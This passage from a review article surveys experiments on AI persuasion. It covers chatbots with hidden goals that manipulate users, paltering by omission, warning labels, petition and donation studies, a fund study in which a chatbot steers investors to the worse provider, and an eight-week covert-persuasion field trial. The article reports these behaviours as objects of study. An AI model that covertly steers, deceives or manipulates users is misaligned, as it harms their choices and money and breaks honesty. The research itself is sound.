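(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two figures in the top row, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

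The shifts to a harmful option include people who switched from one harmful option to another. Sabour and colleagues also treated each person's three decisions as independent in their main comparisons, which overstates the precision. The differences between the neutral and manipulative chatbots are too large for this error to explain them.

The list of strategies made no detectable difference to how many people shifted, and the researchers conclude that a hidden goal alone is enough to cause harm. But even without the list, the chatbot was given the participant's personality traits and told to consider the vulnerabilities that came with them. The experiment shows that a model can manipulate people without a list of techniques, but it leaves open how a model would behave with a commercial goal and no encouragement to exploit anyone.

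Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. Among those choosing products, 87 percent of the people whose chatbot had only a hidden goal found it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29 percent of those whose chatbot also had the strategies. Participants weren't asked about hidden motives. Asking might have revealed more suspicion, but it might also have made some people suspicious who hadn't been before.

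### Arguments that the eight cues miss

An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a chatbot argues that the moon landings were fake. It points out that the flag seems to wave, that the photographs show no stars and that NASA later erased the original tapes. These claims are true, but it leaves out that a rod held up the flag and that the camera settings were too dark to capture stars. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. They suspect it is how GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories after they told it to be accurate.

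The chatbot would weaken the person's ability to reason by withholding evidence they need to judge the claim. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the chatbot's statements, and a judge looking for the eight cues might also miss the omission, since none of the cues covers leaving out important evidence.

A selective argument isn't necessarily manipulative, however. The finance cards in Google's control group were also selective, with three points in favor of one fund and three against the other. But they were labeled "bulls say" and "bears say", so readers could tell that each card gave one side. The chatbots had a hidden goal, so participants had less reason to look for what was missing.

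The cue count can also miss a false argument. A chatbot might say, without appealing to fear, guilt or urgency, that a clinical trial found a supplement to be safe, when no such trial took place. If the chatbot invented the trial to win the person over, that is deception, which is a form of manipulation. If it repeated a mistake from its training data, the person is just as misled, but not deliberately. A fact-check would catch the false claim in both cases, but an investigator would also need evidence such as the chatbot's instructions to tell them apart.

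Appeals to fear raise the opposite problem. A warning about side effects counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents the danger, so a rater has to know how dangerous the supplement is. Such judgments may be one reason the raters in Google's study agreed so little.

Different lists of techniques also give different rates. Sabour and colleagues' list includes inventing information and presenting drawbacks as benefits. The most common technique in their experiment, encouraging people to imagine how good a choice would make them feel, appeared in 30 percent of replies about products and 46 percent of replies about emotional problems. Google's eight cues don't include that technique, so the propensity figures from the two studies can't be compared.

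### Showing users the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISARM, a chat interface that labels manipulative messages during the conversation. Users can open a label to see which words triggered it, which tactic the chatbot is using and what hidden goal the tactic may serve.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. The interviewees rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and found the amount of information overwhelming. The researchers removed the panel and kept the short labels. They also made the chatbot subtler, because interviewees had often recognized the manipulation without help.

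In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those who used DISARM moved 78 percent less toward that goal than those who didn't. That reduction is larger than the 48 percent Orchinik and Rand found for a general warning about AI, but the chatbots and topics were different, and DISARM users were also told about the hidden goal.

The labels may work by helping people recognize particular tactics, or by making them distrust the chatbot. Participants who saw the labels rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. That distrust was justified in this experiment, because every participant was talking with a manipulative chatbot.

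In ordinary use, people would also use the interface with honest chatbots, and a false alarm could lead them to reject good advice. False alarms could be common. On the harder set of replies in Google's study, human raters judged about three in ten of the model judge's flags to be wrong. Smith and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too skeptical of AI. To measure this effect, researchers could give some participants an honest chatbot, add false alarms to some of their conversations, and count how often they reject good advice.

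## From stated beliefs to choices and payments

A conversation can change what a person does without much changing what they believe, or the reverse. For example, someone who already strongly supports a petition to protect Britain's trees can't move much further up a rating scale, but may never have signed it. If a chatbot gets them to sign, their behavior has changed but their belief hardly has. Someone else may come to agree with the petition but still not sign, because they don't want to give a charity their email address.

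Outcomes also differ in what they cost the participant:

| Outcome | Example | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Support for the petition rises from 5 to 6 out of 7 | A few seconds |
| Stated intention | She says she would vote for a candidate who protects trees | Nothing yet |
| Signature | She signs the petition | Her name, her email address and some unwanted emails |
| Bonus given up | She donates 40p of the £1 she has just earned | 40p she didn't have an hour ago |
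| Real loss | She sets up a monthly payment from her own account | Money she had plans for |

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the types of AI persuasion they tested moved attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and raised stated support for candidates who shared the AI's position. But people can state an intention as easily as they can give a rating, and a changed belief may not lead to even a slightly more public act, as Costello and colleagues found with posts about conspiracy theories.

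### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured signatures on real petitions. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes. Most heard it argue for one of eight petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling with it. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the campaign group.

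| Experiment | Outcome | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Signed the petition | +12.8 pp |
| September 2025 | Share of bonus donated to the campaign group | +4.9 pp (8p) |
| September 2025 | Clicks in a dull task that earned the group 3p per click | +2.3 clicks |
| September 2025 | Left the money with the group instead of switching to another charity | +11.3 pp |
| March 2026 | Signed the petition | +19.7 pp |
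| March 2026 | Gave a 25p allocation to the group | +6.1 pp |

The extra clicks are the weakest result. Without the petition on child poverty, they are no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment used newer models, two new issues and several strategies designed to produce action, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The new strategies can't account for all of it, because both experiments also used a prompt to give information about the issue, and that prompt raised signing by about 12 points in the first and about 16 in the second.

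As with other active controls, some of the effect may come simply from thinking about the cause, which a leaflet or a volunteer could also have prompted.

### When attitudes and actions come apart

Chatbots that changed attitudes more did not reliably collect more signatures. The first experiment tested five models in three types of conversation, for 15 conditions in total. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

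These correlations compare conditions, not people, so the people who signed may still have been more likely than others to have changed their minds. The correlations are also too imprecise to distinguish no relationship from a fairly strong one. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the correlation across eight conditions is about −0.6 to 0.8.

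The comparison between prompts is better evidence. In the first experiment, the prompt to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for randomly chosen prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount. In the second, the same prompt was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. In both experiments, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but had no clear correlation with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). So the explanation that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information may hold for opinions but not for actions.

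It is less clear what leads people to act. Getting them to plan when and how they would sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific promises raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. But even the information prompt raised it by 16.2, so the choice of technique mattered much less than whether the conversation took place.

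Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest a distinction, familiar from election campaigns, between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The researchers checked whether supporters had no room left to move up the rating scale, but this didn't explain the pattern. An evaluation that records only ratings would miss much of a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with it.

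### Giving away a bonus

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used these results to design their last experiment against human experts. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

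Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). Each point is worth a penny per participant, so the AI brought in about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more. The AI's lead of 14.7 points is well established (11.3 to 18.1). It is less certain that the AI was more than three times as effective, because that ratio is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which is estimated imprecisely.

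The average donation was higher with the AI than with the canvassers, both because more people gave and because donors gave more. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 points, or about 13p, higher.

Suppose 75 of every 100 people gave 70p each to the canvassers, for a total of £52.50. With the AI, 81 people would give about 83p each, or £67 in total. Roughly two-thirds of the extra money would come from larger gifts and the rest from additional donors. Larger gifts would also account for more than half of the gain at other starting levels that fit the reported differences.

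The two groups of donors contain different people, though, so the difference in their average gifts isn't purely an effect of the AI. If the additional donors were reluctant and gave little, they lowered the average gift in the AI group, and the AI raised the other donors' gifts by more than 13p.

The effect on donations was over four times as large as in the first petition experiment, where the AI added 4.9 points. In that experiment, the researchers had told the chatbots to get a signature, and the donation was a by-product. The charities, models and bonuses also differed. The measured effect of AI on giving therefore depends heavily on what the AI asks for and on whose behalf.

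### Answering for prize money

Donation experiments can't show whether AI leads people into bad decisions, because giving 40p to a children's charity isn't a mistake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with right answers and gave prizes for accuracy.

In the main experiment, 888 Americans each answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the *Beagle* was Darwin's ship. Some worked alone, and the others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader, who could also win a prize. A random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up experiment tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions, with its own group of people working alone.

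| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it misled people and raised it by 12.2 points when it helped them. The larger drop doesn't show that misleading people is easier, because on many questions nearly everyone was right without help, leaving little room for improvement. When the researchers removed the 12 easiest questions, the gain (15.3 points) was larger than the loss (10.9 points).

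Claude argued for each side about half the time, so the people it talked with were right on about 69 percent of questions, roughly as often as people working alone. But they were much more confident (78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5). Unwarranted confidence could be as harmful as the error itself for someone who has to decide whether to check an answer.

The earnings are less informative than the accuracy. Everyone received £5 for taking part. Prizes of £10 went to the 50 most accurate of the 708 people who had a persuader and to the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. Average prize money was therefore about 71p with a persuader and £1.39 without one. Persuasion could change who won a prize, but not how much each group earned. Earnings also can't be divided between truthful and deceptive persuasion, because each person met both in the same quiz. A wrong answer reduced someone's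 chance of winning £10 but couldn't take away money they already had.

Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, even though participants learned the correct answers only at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that people caught Claude defending answers they knew to be wrong and trusted it less afterward. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and it applies only where people know enough to catch some of the errors.

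### Choosing the worse fund

In an experiment from the University of Bayreuth, the choice itself determined what participants earned. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had investors divide 100 units of experimental money between savings and an index fund in each of six periods. The investors then chose between two fund providers. Both tracked the same fictional index, but Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent. The payout was:

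(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both providers, so the amount invested determines which one is better. For someone who invests 30 units per period, A leaves 28 × 0.91 = 25.5 before growth and B leaves 24 × 0.97 = 23.3. For someone who invests all 100, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. A is better below about 67 units and B is better above that. Choosing the worse provider for the amount invested is a mistake however the index performs, even for a person who likes risk.

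Investors could ask a chatbot or a person for advice. A random draw decided which provider the adviser promoted. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot supplied by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

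Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better provider. The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, was not especially persuasive by 2026 standards, and the researchers gave it no arguments or techniques. In a separate test with neutral instructions, it identified the better provider 99 percent of the time, so the harm came from the instruction to promote the worse provider rather than from an inability to tell which was better.

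Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. This made no detectable difference. A small exploratory group of professional financial advisers had more influence than the untrained advisers but less than the chatbot. That result concerns professionals as persuaders, so it doesn't show how they would respond to the chatbot.

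The design is closer to a real financial decision than a donation is, because fees hide the better option and the adviser has an interest in the outcome. But the sums were tiny. At 400 units to £1, the fees and the odds of the index rising imply that choosing the worse provider cost at most about 9p on average for someone who invested the minimum of 15 units, and less than 6p for someone who invested everything.

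### How much a £1 stake can show

These participants earned roughly £10 to £12 an hour, so the £1 bonus was five or six minutes' pay. A donation is still better evidence than a rating, because a person who only wants to please the researcher can do so on a rating scale without giving up any money. Small stakes also matter less when researchers compare two persuaders. The canvassers and the AI both asked for part of a £1 bonus, so its size alone can't explain why the AI got more.

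The first petition experiment randomly set the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, which allows a limited test of whether the effect shrinks as the stake grows. The AI raised donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses. If the groups were equally large, the increase was about 4p for the two smaller bonuses. As a share of the money available, the increase was about 4 percent for the larger bonuses and 5 percent for the smaller ones, but the figures are rounded, so this difference may not be real. Within this range, a larger stake didn't make the effect disappear.

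Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that advisers can lead people to make the same kind of mistake with their own savings as in the fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which insurance agents and brokers on commission sold customers products that were strictly worse than an available alternative.

A range from 50p to £4 is still very narrow compared with the gap between £4 and a pension. Participants had only just received the bonus, and many people give up such money more easily than their wages. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36.50. The fund investors had little reason to spend ten minutes comparing fees to save 9p, whereas someone choosing where to invest £50,000 might do the arithmetic or ask someone else. Both papers on donations describe the actions they measured as low-cost or low-stakes, and Hackenburg, Wagner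 and colleagues note that the results may differ for votes, large or recurring gifts and compliance with public health policy.

Higher stakes wouldn't necessarily protect people. When more is at stake, people have more reason to check an argument, but also more reason to seek advice, and the chatbot may seem the best-informed adviser. Liu and colleagues point out that low stakes can make persuasion easier or harder, because people have less reason to defend what they believe but also less reason to think carefully about the arguments. The £1 experiments show that AI can change actions as well as answers, but they can't be used to estimate the effect on a decision worth thousands of pounds, and that effect might not be smaller.

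Some critics doubt that the results apply outside the studies at all. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in these studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in practice. Linch counts building relationships and shaping mass opinion as persuasion, and a ten-minute text chat with a stranger tests little of either.

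But a lack of visible effects could have a simpler cause than the size of the stakes. The participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and few people outside a study would let an unknown chatbot spend ten minutes asking them for money. That would limit how many people AI persuades, but those who did have the conversation would be no harder to persuade.

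## How long effects last and how large they are in ordinary use

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 percent of the original effect remained a month after one set of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42 percent after another. At those rates, a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

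The experiments comparing AI with human experts had a much longer follow-up. Of the roughly 4,050 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the same policies again a median of ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

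Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI kept 14 percent of its effect and the humans kept 5 percent. The human figure is too imprecise to show that the AI's effect lasts longer, but nothing suggests that it fades sooner. The researchers had some reason to expect that it would, since the AI's rapid messages may leave people little time to think and hasty changes of opinion tend not to last.

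Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points on the day of the experiment to 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). But the charity still had the first donations. When the aim is a single payment, signature or vote, the effect only has to last until the person acts.

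### How fast the effect fades

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed up an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for giving immigrants without legal status access to cheaper college tuition. Participants answered three related questions on a five-point scale. The average effect was 0.363 points right after the conversation and 0.206 points five weeks later, or 57 percent of the initial effect. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher making the case faded at the same rate.

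The share of the effect that remains also depends on how researchers measure it. On the tuition question alone, the proportion of people expressing any support rose by about 13 percentage points at first. Five weeks later it was still up by about 5 points, so by that measure less than 40 percent of the effect remained.

The most detailed record of how persuasion fades comes from a pilot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They paid users of their own chatbot to discuss social media with it. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue to some users that social media benefits mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The two groups' views differed by 0.17 SD while the instructions were active, 0.10 SD three weeks later, and 0.06 to 0.08 SD over the following weeks. After about nine weeks, the difference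 was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

| Persuader | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Slanted chatbot, social media | About 9 weeks | 16% (not significant) |
| Several AI models, British policies | Median 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, British policies | Median 10 months | 5% (not significant) |

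The rows differ in topic, model and participants, so they can't be joined into a single curve. Other outcomes fade at quite different rates. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of that effect faded within a week.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) is an exception. People who had a reflective conversation with an AI scored 0.187 points higher on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, and the difference was the same 14 days later. With 400 participants, the study could have missed a fade of up to about half the effect. The conversation also encouraged a habit of mind, which people may hear fewer arguments against than an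 opinion on a disputed policy.

### People who don't come back

About a third of the participants in the long follow-ups never answered the second survey, and this could distort the results even if equal numbers drop out of each group. Suppose a conversation leaves 50 people with a lasting change of 4 points and another 50 with none, so the true average is 2 points. If 45 of the first 50 return but only 25 of the others, the average among those who return is 45 × 4 / 70, or about 2.6 points. The control group may also have a return rate of 70 percent, so comparing return rates wouldn't reveal the problem. If the people who changed most are instead less likely to return, the measured average would be too low.

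Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues calculated the 12.9-point and 1.9-point figures from the same conversations, so the drop can't come from comparing different people. Return rates didn't differ between the AI and human groups. The AI's lead held when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when they calculated best and worst cases for the missing participants. These checks support the finding that the AI stayed ahead of the humans, but they are weaker evidence that the 1.9-point figure applies to people who never came back.

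### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these effects came from conversations that researchers paid for and whose topics they chose. Velez and colleagues designed their main experiment to find out what happens when a chatbot that people use for their own purposes takes a side without saying so.

They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot built for the study. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and most other features of a commercial product. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

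- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** For eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Control (1,106 people):** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people):** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

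The hidden instruction told the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add one or two sentences supporting its side, at most once per conversation. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In each group, 81 percent of participants answered the final survey.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
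|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in SD | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |

A single overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert arguments. The covert effect is statistically significant only by a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the chatbot's side. The researchers had registered that test in advance, but the confidence interval just reaches zero. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the researchers detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

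### The effect on people who received the arguments

Many people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversation with only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. They estimate that reaching 60 percent without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

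The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, including those who saw nothing. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided it by the difference in exposure between the groups. They counted people as treated if the chatbot had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation, which is stricter than counting any mention of basic income. Among those who answered the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share of treated people by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then:

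average effect = share treated × effect on treated people

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on treated people

effect on treated people = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14 SD. The calculation depends on random assignment and two further assumptions. The first is that the instruction changed views only through the conversations counted as treatment. If hedged mentions that didn't count also changed people's views, they account for part of the 0.034, and 0.07 is too high. The second is that the instruction never prevented a persuasive conversation that would otherwise have taken place. This is fairly safe, because only about 1 percent of people with the ordinary chatbot had such a conversation.

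The result describes people whose everyday conversations gave the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them. Those who never mention money or work might respond differently. The result also doesn't distinguish between people who saw one argument and people who saw six.

### Why rare exposure explains only part of the gap

If the covert arguments had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, the people who saw them would have moved by 0.36 SD. Only 51% of the group saw them, so the group average would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was about a fifth of that, so the covert arguments moved the people who saw them about a fifth as much as the overt conversation would have.

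Views moved more in a separate test, in which people had an overt conversation about basic income with one of the same two models. The shift was 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in ordinary use and 212 in the overt conversations. A passing remark gives a reader less to consider, and someone asking for help with a household budget may skip it.

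The social media pilot lies between these two cases. Its chatbot also hid its aim, but the researchers had paid participants to discuss the subject, and the participants' views moved by 0.17 SD. The topic and the comparison group were different, so this is only a rough indication that a covert argument works better when the user is already discussing the issue.

Fading probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before the survey. Among respondents who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on treated people was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. However, Velez and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the results, and people who chat about the economy the day before a survey may be unusual. A fairer comparison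 would measure both groups some weeks later. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

They also checked whether people who received more arguments changed their views more. Using conversations from before the experiment, they predicted how many opportunities each person would give the chatbot to make an argument. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.8. The effect was no larger in the first group. But if each persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the average effect, one more would have added only about 0.03 SD, and the test wasn't precise enough to detect that. It is still unknown whether the effects of dozens of such arguments would add up.

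### Exposure multiplied by acceptance

Chen, Kalla and colleagues built the same distinction into a general method for judging the risk. They took it from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that a person has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The number of people persuaded is then a product:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

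To estimate the middle term, the researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to chat with a bot. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages. Half of all American adults is about 130 million people. At that rate of engagement, and with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points:

130,000,000 × (73 / 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 people

Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of people who talk with it would double this number. But fewer than one person in a hundred engaged, so engagement could in principle rise a hundredfold, while the effect of a conversation could grow far less. Simon similarly argues that persuasion is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder.

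The same paper estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. This comparison assumes that the chatbot's whole effect would survive in the real world, but that only 1 percent of a campaign video's effect in a survey would. The researchers had asked 12 experts for the campaign video figure, and 1 percent was the lowest answer; the median was 14 percent. With the median, an ad that costs 5 cents per viewing would persuade 0.7 percent of viewers instead of 0.05 percent, and the traditional cost per persuaded voter would be about $7.

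Chen, Kalla and colleagues say they may be overstating the chatbot's effectiveness, and that people who came through the ads engaged less in the chat than paid survey participants did. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they tested, which would lower the chatbot's cost, but probably not enough to compete with $7. It is therefore doubtful that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply. The researchers also found ads much easier to scale. They estimated that a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people, whereas Prolific, their cheapest source of conversations, had around 110,000 active users in the US.

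### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. A company that pushed its views harder would also risk losing customers. Even the restrained instruction made people 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group. Because a covert campaign has to appear in the chatbot's replies, outside auditors could look for it by asking the same questions over time.

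The experiment covered only one issue, basic income. The researchers chose it because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits into many conversations, so they would expect smaller effects on most other political issues. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that a secret campaign would have little effect on an issue like abortion, which came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations. But a company could also tilt its answers across many subjects at once, and the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have.

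The instruction was also much gentler than it could have been. A less cautious company might let the chatbot write several paragraphs, return to the subject in later conversations or steer its web searches toward favorable sources. It could also train the model to persuade, which made open models noticeably more persuasive in the *Science* study. Each step would probably increase the effect, though the first two would also make the persuasion easier to notice. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which may have made them warier. But the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would.

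People may also come to talk about politics with chatbots more often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. Even a subject that comes up in a small share of conversations can eventually reach many people if they use chatbots heavily. In the experiment, basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, but 60 percent of the group encountered it because each person had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks.

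The experiment is a good test of the danger that a company will secretly slant a general-purpose assistant. It is less relevant to a fundraising bot that contacts people openly, or to someone who asks a chatbot which investment to choose. People who ask for advice have already started the conversation and want the answer, so getting them to see the message is no longer the obstacle.

### Repeated advice and feedback

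How much influence an adviser keeps should then depend on whether people notice bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an AI that argued for an assigned answer.

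In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others weren't. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
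|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to distrust the AI that had always been wrong, but for people who got none, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the last row could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers randomly assigned both the feedback and the AI's record, and switching on the final question always meant giving up a correct answer.

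In the second experiment, participants rated the AI that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they still followed both equally often on the final question. Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

A reliable record mostly preserved the trust people had from the start. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When people disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, they switched to GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and to a human's answer 50 percent of the time. All of these participants received feedback. By the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded people 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the record made no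 significant difference.

These results seem to conflict with the prize quiz run by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, in which Claude lost influence even without feedback. However, participants in that quiz may have known enough to catch some of Claude's errors. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, people also resisted false answers on questions they felt sure about, but this didn't make them more cautious on the final question, where they were unsure. People who know a subject can notice bad advice without being given feedback, but this may not make them more careful on subjects they know less about, where they most need advice.

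The experiments were short and artificial. Conversations in the first one averaged little more than a minute, and most participants across the series were psychology students. The assistant was wrong every time, unlike any real assistant. Participants also got better feedback than people usually do. Someone who follows bad career advice may wait years for the result, and even then can't be sure the advice caused it.

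Ordinary use of a chatbot over several days seems to make people more receptive to it, at least when nothing goes wrong. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no information about the person in the third. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, judge it more competent and be more willing to take its advice.

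Personalization added little to this. It didn't affect how close people felt, and on the first day people were less willing to take advice from the personalized chatbots. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. In a final task, participants could accept the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Neither form of personalization led people to accept more of the impossible ones.

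The study had no group without a chatbot, and the analysis includes only people who completed all five days. About one in ten participants dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less. The topic also changed each day, which could have affected the ratings. Still, the increase is consistent with the field experiment, where average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the four weeks before any persuasion began.

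It isn't yet clear whether this growing trust makes people easier to persuade. The covert arguments had a larger effect on people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for the others), but the difference could be due to chance. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how long people use a helpful assistant before it starts arguing for a side.

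## How professionals respond to AI advice

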